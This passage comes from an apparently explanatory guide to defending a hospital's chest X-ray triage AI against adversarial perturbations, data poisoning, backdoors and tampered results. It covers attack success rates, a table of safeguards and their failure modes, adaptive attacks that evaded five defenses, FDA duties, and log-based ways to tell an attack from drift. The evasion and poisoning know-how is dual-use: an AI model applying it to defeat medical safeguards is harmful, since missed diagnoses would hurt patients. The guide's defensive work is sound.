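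Withholding is appropriate for automatic rule-out, because every collapsed lung the attack hides counts. At a success rate of 30%, the attack affects 15 of the 50 patients, and at 26%, the bottom of the measured range, it affects 13. More testing would not bring that number below 5.

Suppose the manufacturer offers a new version for rule-out that detects 99% of collapsed lungs, and reports that none of 300 FGSM attacks succeeded. To stay within the limit, B needs the attack success rate to be no more than 10%, and a test with FGSM alone can't establish that. B asks the manufacturer to run PGD with increasing numbers of steps, and an attack that doesn't use gradients, on 400 collapsed lungs that the new version detects. To pass, the strongest attack must make the tool miss no more than 28 of them, because 28 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.9%. B sets a deadline for the manufacturer's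 answer and keeps the tool switched off until then.

Even a good answer would cover only perturbations. An intruder could still change the result itself to "clear", so B would also have to protect the results. A request like this is worth making only if the answer could change the decision, which it could not for the queue-ordering tool with the one-hour rule.

### What each safeguard stops, and how it fails

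| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Intruders who alter images or results | Staff time, replacing old equipment | Stolen password, or an insider with legitimate access |
| Signed images and results | Changes made in transit or in storage | Every supplier on the route has to support it | Change made before signing, or a stolen signing key |
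| Adversarial training | Small perturbations | Some ordinary accuracy | Larger or different changes, unfamiliar images |
| Input detector | Perturbed images | Checking false alarms | Attacker adapts to the detector |
| Disagreement among several models | Poisoning, and attacks built for one model | Extra licenses, checking disagreements | The models share the weakness |
| Independent human reading | Wrong outputs, whatever the cause | Radiologists' time | The radiologist's copy is altered too |

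Defenses inside the model have the weakest record against an attacker who knows the defense and adapts the attack to it. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) report that such an attacker evaded five advanced defenses and fooled the model each time. They call their study qualitative, so it is better evidence that these defenses can fail than of how often they would. The result agrees with what Athalye and colleagues found for defenses on everyday images. Levy and colleagues recommend securing the system around the model and digitally signing the images instead.

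To add a digital signature, the X-ray machine computes a hash of the image and signs the hash with a secret key. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check that it agrees with the signed one. Changing even one pixel of the signed image makes the check fail, regardless of the size of the perturbation or how much the attacker knows about the model.

At hospital B, the gateway removes the patient's identity, which would break a signature on the whole file. The signature would have to cover the pixels separately, and the tool would have to check it before shrinking the image. The tool would also need to sign its results, so that nobody could change a priority undetected. An intruder could still delete a message, but if the worklist software compared the number of X-rays sent with the number of results received, B's staff would notice.

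DICOM signatures don't stop someone at the X-ray machine from altering an image before the machine signs it. They also depend on suppliers supporting them, so hospital B may have to make that support a condition of purchase.

Adversarial training has a cost even when nobody attacks. In the lymph node study by Alhamoud and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 4 percentage points at the training hospitals, and much of the protection disappeared at the unseen one. Suppose it reduced the sensitivity of B's tool by 2 points, from 90% to 88%. The tool would miss 8 more of B's 400 collapsed lungs each year, and with 20% not caught, that would affect

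400 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 1.6 patients a year

If the training also halved the attack's success rate from 30% to 15%, it would spare 50 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 1.5 patients, but only in a year with an attack. On these figures, B would benefit only if someone attacked it about once a year. The balance would differ for rule-out, or for a tool that lost no sensitivity.

An input detector also costs something every day, because staff have to check its false alarms.

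Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models and having people investigate the disagreements. For a radiology tool, they would run the current version alongside the previous two and models from other manufacturers. Radiologists would then review cases in which the current version disagrees with the older ones about particular groups of patients. The researchers label every version of this scheme "unvalidated" and have not assessed its computing costs or whether clinics could run it.

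The older versions could expose poisoning that entered with the latest update, but not a backdoor present from the start. They would probably be a poor check on perturbations, because attacks transfer best between similar models. A model from another manufacturer would be more useful for that. Reviewing disagreements could also become a burden. If two models disagreed on 5% of B's X-rays, someone would have to review 1,000 cases a year.

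Independent human reading is the safeguard that would add the least work at B, because radiologists there already read every X-ray. They would only have to record a finding before seeing the tool's output. In automatic rule-out, the same safeguard would eliminate all the reading time saved. Reading 20,000 X-rays a year at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours.

B's staff should therefore start with access control, signed results and the one-hour rule, which also work against an intruder who never touches the model. Many of the measures are ordinary hospital security. The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published guidelines for radiology staff and archive administrators in 2025. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), several people who wrote the guidelines describe physical, technical and administrative safeguards that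 depend on one another. One of them, Reza Forghani, warns that criminals can use stolen passwords from outside the hospital, and says nobody should load a USB drive or a patient's disc of scans into the hospital's systems without checking it first.

### Duties under US rules

Suppose hospital B is in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Hospitals elsewhere are subject to other laws and can't assume the same division of duties.

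B's triage tool is a device because it analyzes a medical image. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt, but not software that processes medical images, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. A language model that summarizes referral letters might qualify for the exemption. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* predicts that FDA's January 2026 changes will let more AI decision support reach hospitals without FDA review. If B buys a product that FDA hasn't reviewed, it can't assume the manufacturer has met any of the duties below.

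| Task | Who does it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale | Manufacturer | Binding |
| List of software components | Manufacturer | Binding, but sharing it with hospitals is only recommended |
| Reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA | Manufacturer | Binding |
| Penetration tests, repeated at intervals | Manufacturer | Recommended |
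| Detailed plan for monitoring drift and corrupted input | Manufacturer | Recommended in a draft |
| Attack tests on B's own X-rays | Whoever the contract names | No FDA requirement for the hospital |

The first two duties come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. FDA includes devices that can connect even if their makers never intended them to. The law places the duties on whoever applies to sell the device, normally the manufacturer.

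FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued in February, explains how manufacturers can meet them. Most of the document is advice, and "should" in it means that something is recommended. FDA recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product, and reports that state who the testers were, how independent they were, what they tried and for how long. It also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected input. A manufacturer could run both kinds of test without computing an adversarial perturbation, so B should ask whether anyone attacked the model itself.

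The FDA says manufacturers share responsibility for device security with hospitals, clinicians and patients, but it assigns the testing to manufacturers. Its guidance does not require B to attack the tool before using it. Abtahi and colleagues similarly conclude that regulation in general rarely requires tests of adversarial robustness.

The FDA's advice on AI in particular is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. That makes it more likely that the manufacturer has tested its tool at an outside hospital, though not necessarily B. The draft also names threats specific to AI, including data poisoning and model theft, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The guidance will still be advisory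 once it is final. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA now plans to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year.

FDA is at an earlier stage with generative models. It issued a discussion paper on them in August 2026 and is taking comments until October 19. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The discussion paper suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself. That would matter to B if its letter summarizer ran on another company's model, because that model could change even if the summarizer did not.

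Advice can still affect what manufacturers do. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a dramatic increase in FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. This is one firm's impression, not a count. If a manufacturer has answered such questions for FDA, B can ask it to share the answers under a confidentiality agreement.

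B can also ask for the documents that FDA recommends manufacturers give users, including a machine-readable list of software components, a list of network connections, a description of the security logs, and the date product support ends. FDA also recommends that manufacturers clearly describe any risk they pass on to the user. If the manufacturer expects B to protect the gateway, B should get that in writing before it signs.

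According to Tamang, a Health Sector Coordinating Council working group of more than 400 health care organizations issued guidance in November 2025 that names model poisoning and adversarial attacks as threats needing dedicated incident response plans. He also describes a June 2026 US executive order that directs federal agencies to make security tools easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals. The order doesn't mention poisoning, but it calls for finding out whether grants could pay for advanced AI vulnerability detection. Small hospitals can't budget for this funding because it may not become available.

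### Events that call for a new test

When the tool, the X-ray machines, the threshold or the list of possible attackers changes, B's staff can repeat only the affected steps.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, including local retraining | Ordinary performance and all the attack tests |
| New X-ray machine or image software | The same tests, on images from that machine |
| Changed alert threshold | A recount from saved scores, then the reading test if many more or fewer patients get alerts |
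| New access route, such as remote viewing | The table of attackers, then the attack that the new route allows |
| Newly published attack | That attack on ten detected cases, then a full sample if any flip |
| Changed staffing or reading hours | The reading test with radiologists |

A model update is the easiest of these to overlook. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), Brown and Szewczyk explain that a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application to FDA, then make the changes covered by that plan without applying again. B therefore can't assume its model is unchanged just because FDA hasn't issued a new decision. To detect a change, its staff can submit their 200 reference X-rays every week and compare the scores. They should also ask which version other hospitals are running, because when some hospitals install an update late, several versions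 with different weaknesses are in use at once.

Retesting after a threshold change takes the least work if B saved every test image's score before and after the attack, because B can then recount the successful attacks at the new threshold without rerunning them. The recount is fair only if the attack lowered each score as far as it could. If B lowered the threshold from 50% to 40%, an attack that had stopped at 49% would look harmless, although it might have pushed the score below 40% if it had continued.

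Some changes happen too slowly for anyone to notice, so B should also set a date for the next test. FDA recommends that manufacturers repeat security tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year. B could ask the manufacturer for each year's results and rerun its own attack on a small sample at the same time.

### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a gradual change in a tool's performance as patients, equipment or habits change. In its draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for shifts in input data, changes in how common a disease is, and corrupted data such as missing values or duplicate records. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through 510(k), the route for products similar to one already on sale.

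This monitoring would probably miss an attack on selected patients, because a perturbed X-ray is a valid file with no missing values and the attack barely changes the average. B sees about 33 collapsed lungs a month, of which the tool ordinarily misses 3 or 4. The 30 hidden alerts in the earlier example, spread over a year, would add 2 or 3 a month and bring the total to about 6. But even without an attack, B would expect 6 or more misses in about one month out of nine (11%).

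B can learn much more from individual cases than from the average. Whenever a radiologist reports a collapsed lung that the tool didn't flag, B's staff can resubmit the archived X-ray to the same version of the tool, bypassing the gateway. If the tool can't recognize that collapsed lung, it will miss it again. If it now flags the X-ray, the first copy was probably altered on the way, or the tool's settings have changed, which B would detect with the reference X-rays. Even in a year with an attack, staff would resubmit only one or two X-rays a week.

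The check can't reveal a change made at the X-ray machine, because the archive's copy contains the same change, and it never starts if the radiologist also misses the collapsed lung.

To make such comparisons possible, B's staff should log for every X-ray:

- the machine that took it, and a hash of the pixels at the machine, at the router and on arrival at the model
- the model version, threshold and score
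- the priority that the tool sent and the one that the worklist received
- the radiologist's finding, and the time of the reading
- every login and settings change on the router, gateway and archive

Each cause leaves different traces in these records. With drift, the hashes match along the route, and scores shift for many patients, often those from one machine or after a certain date. A perturbation added at the gateway makes the last hash differ from the one before it. If someone has deleted a priority, the tool's record shows an alert that the worklist never received. A backdoor is harder to recognize, because the hashes match and the scores look normal until the trigger appears. Staff would have to look for what the misread images have in common.

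An intruder who controls the gateway could also rewrite its logs, so B should copy each entry, as it is written, to a separate system with a different password. If the tool runs in the manufacturer's cloud, the manufacturer holds the last hash and the score, so the contract has to give B access to both. Abtahi and colleagues point out that US and European privacy law may restrict the search for patterns by limiting comparisons across patients and hospitals, which are the most likely to expose a poisoned model.

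If a hash doesn't match, B's staff first switch off the tool's priorities and go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, with the one-hour rule still in force. Before anyone repairs the gateway, they save the logs and both copies of the image, since the repair may destroy the evidence. They then resubmit the archive's copy of every X-ray taken since the last day all the hashes matched. B takes about 55 X-rays a day, so staff would resubmit about 55 if the mismatch was noticed after one day and more than 1,600 if it was noticed after a month. For each patient whose result changes, a doctor checks whether the diagnosis was late and whether the patient needs to be called back.

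B also tells the manufacturer, which has to report serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA and can warn other hospitals that use the tool. An error that looks like a rare accident is worth reporting too. FDA gives the example of a fault that seems acceptable because it occurs only occasionally in normal use, until an attacker learns to trigger it every time.
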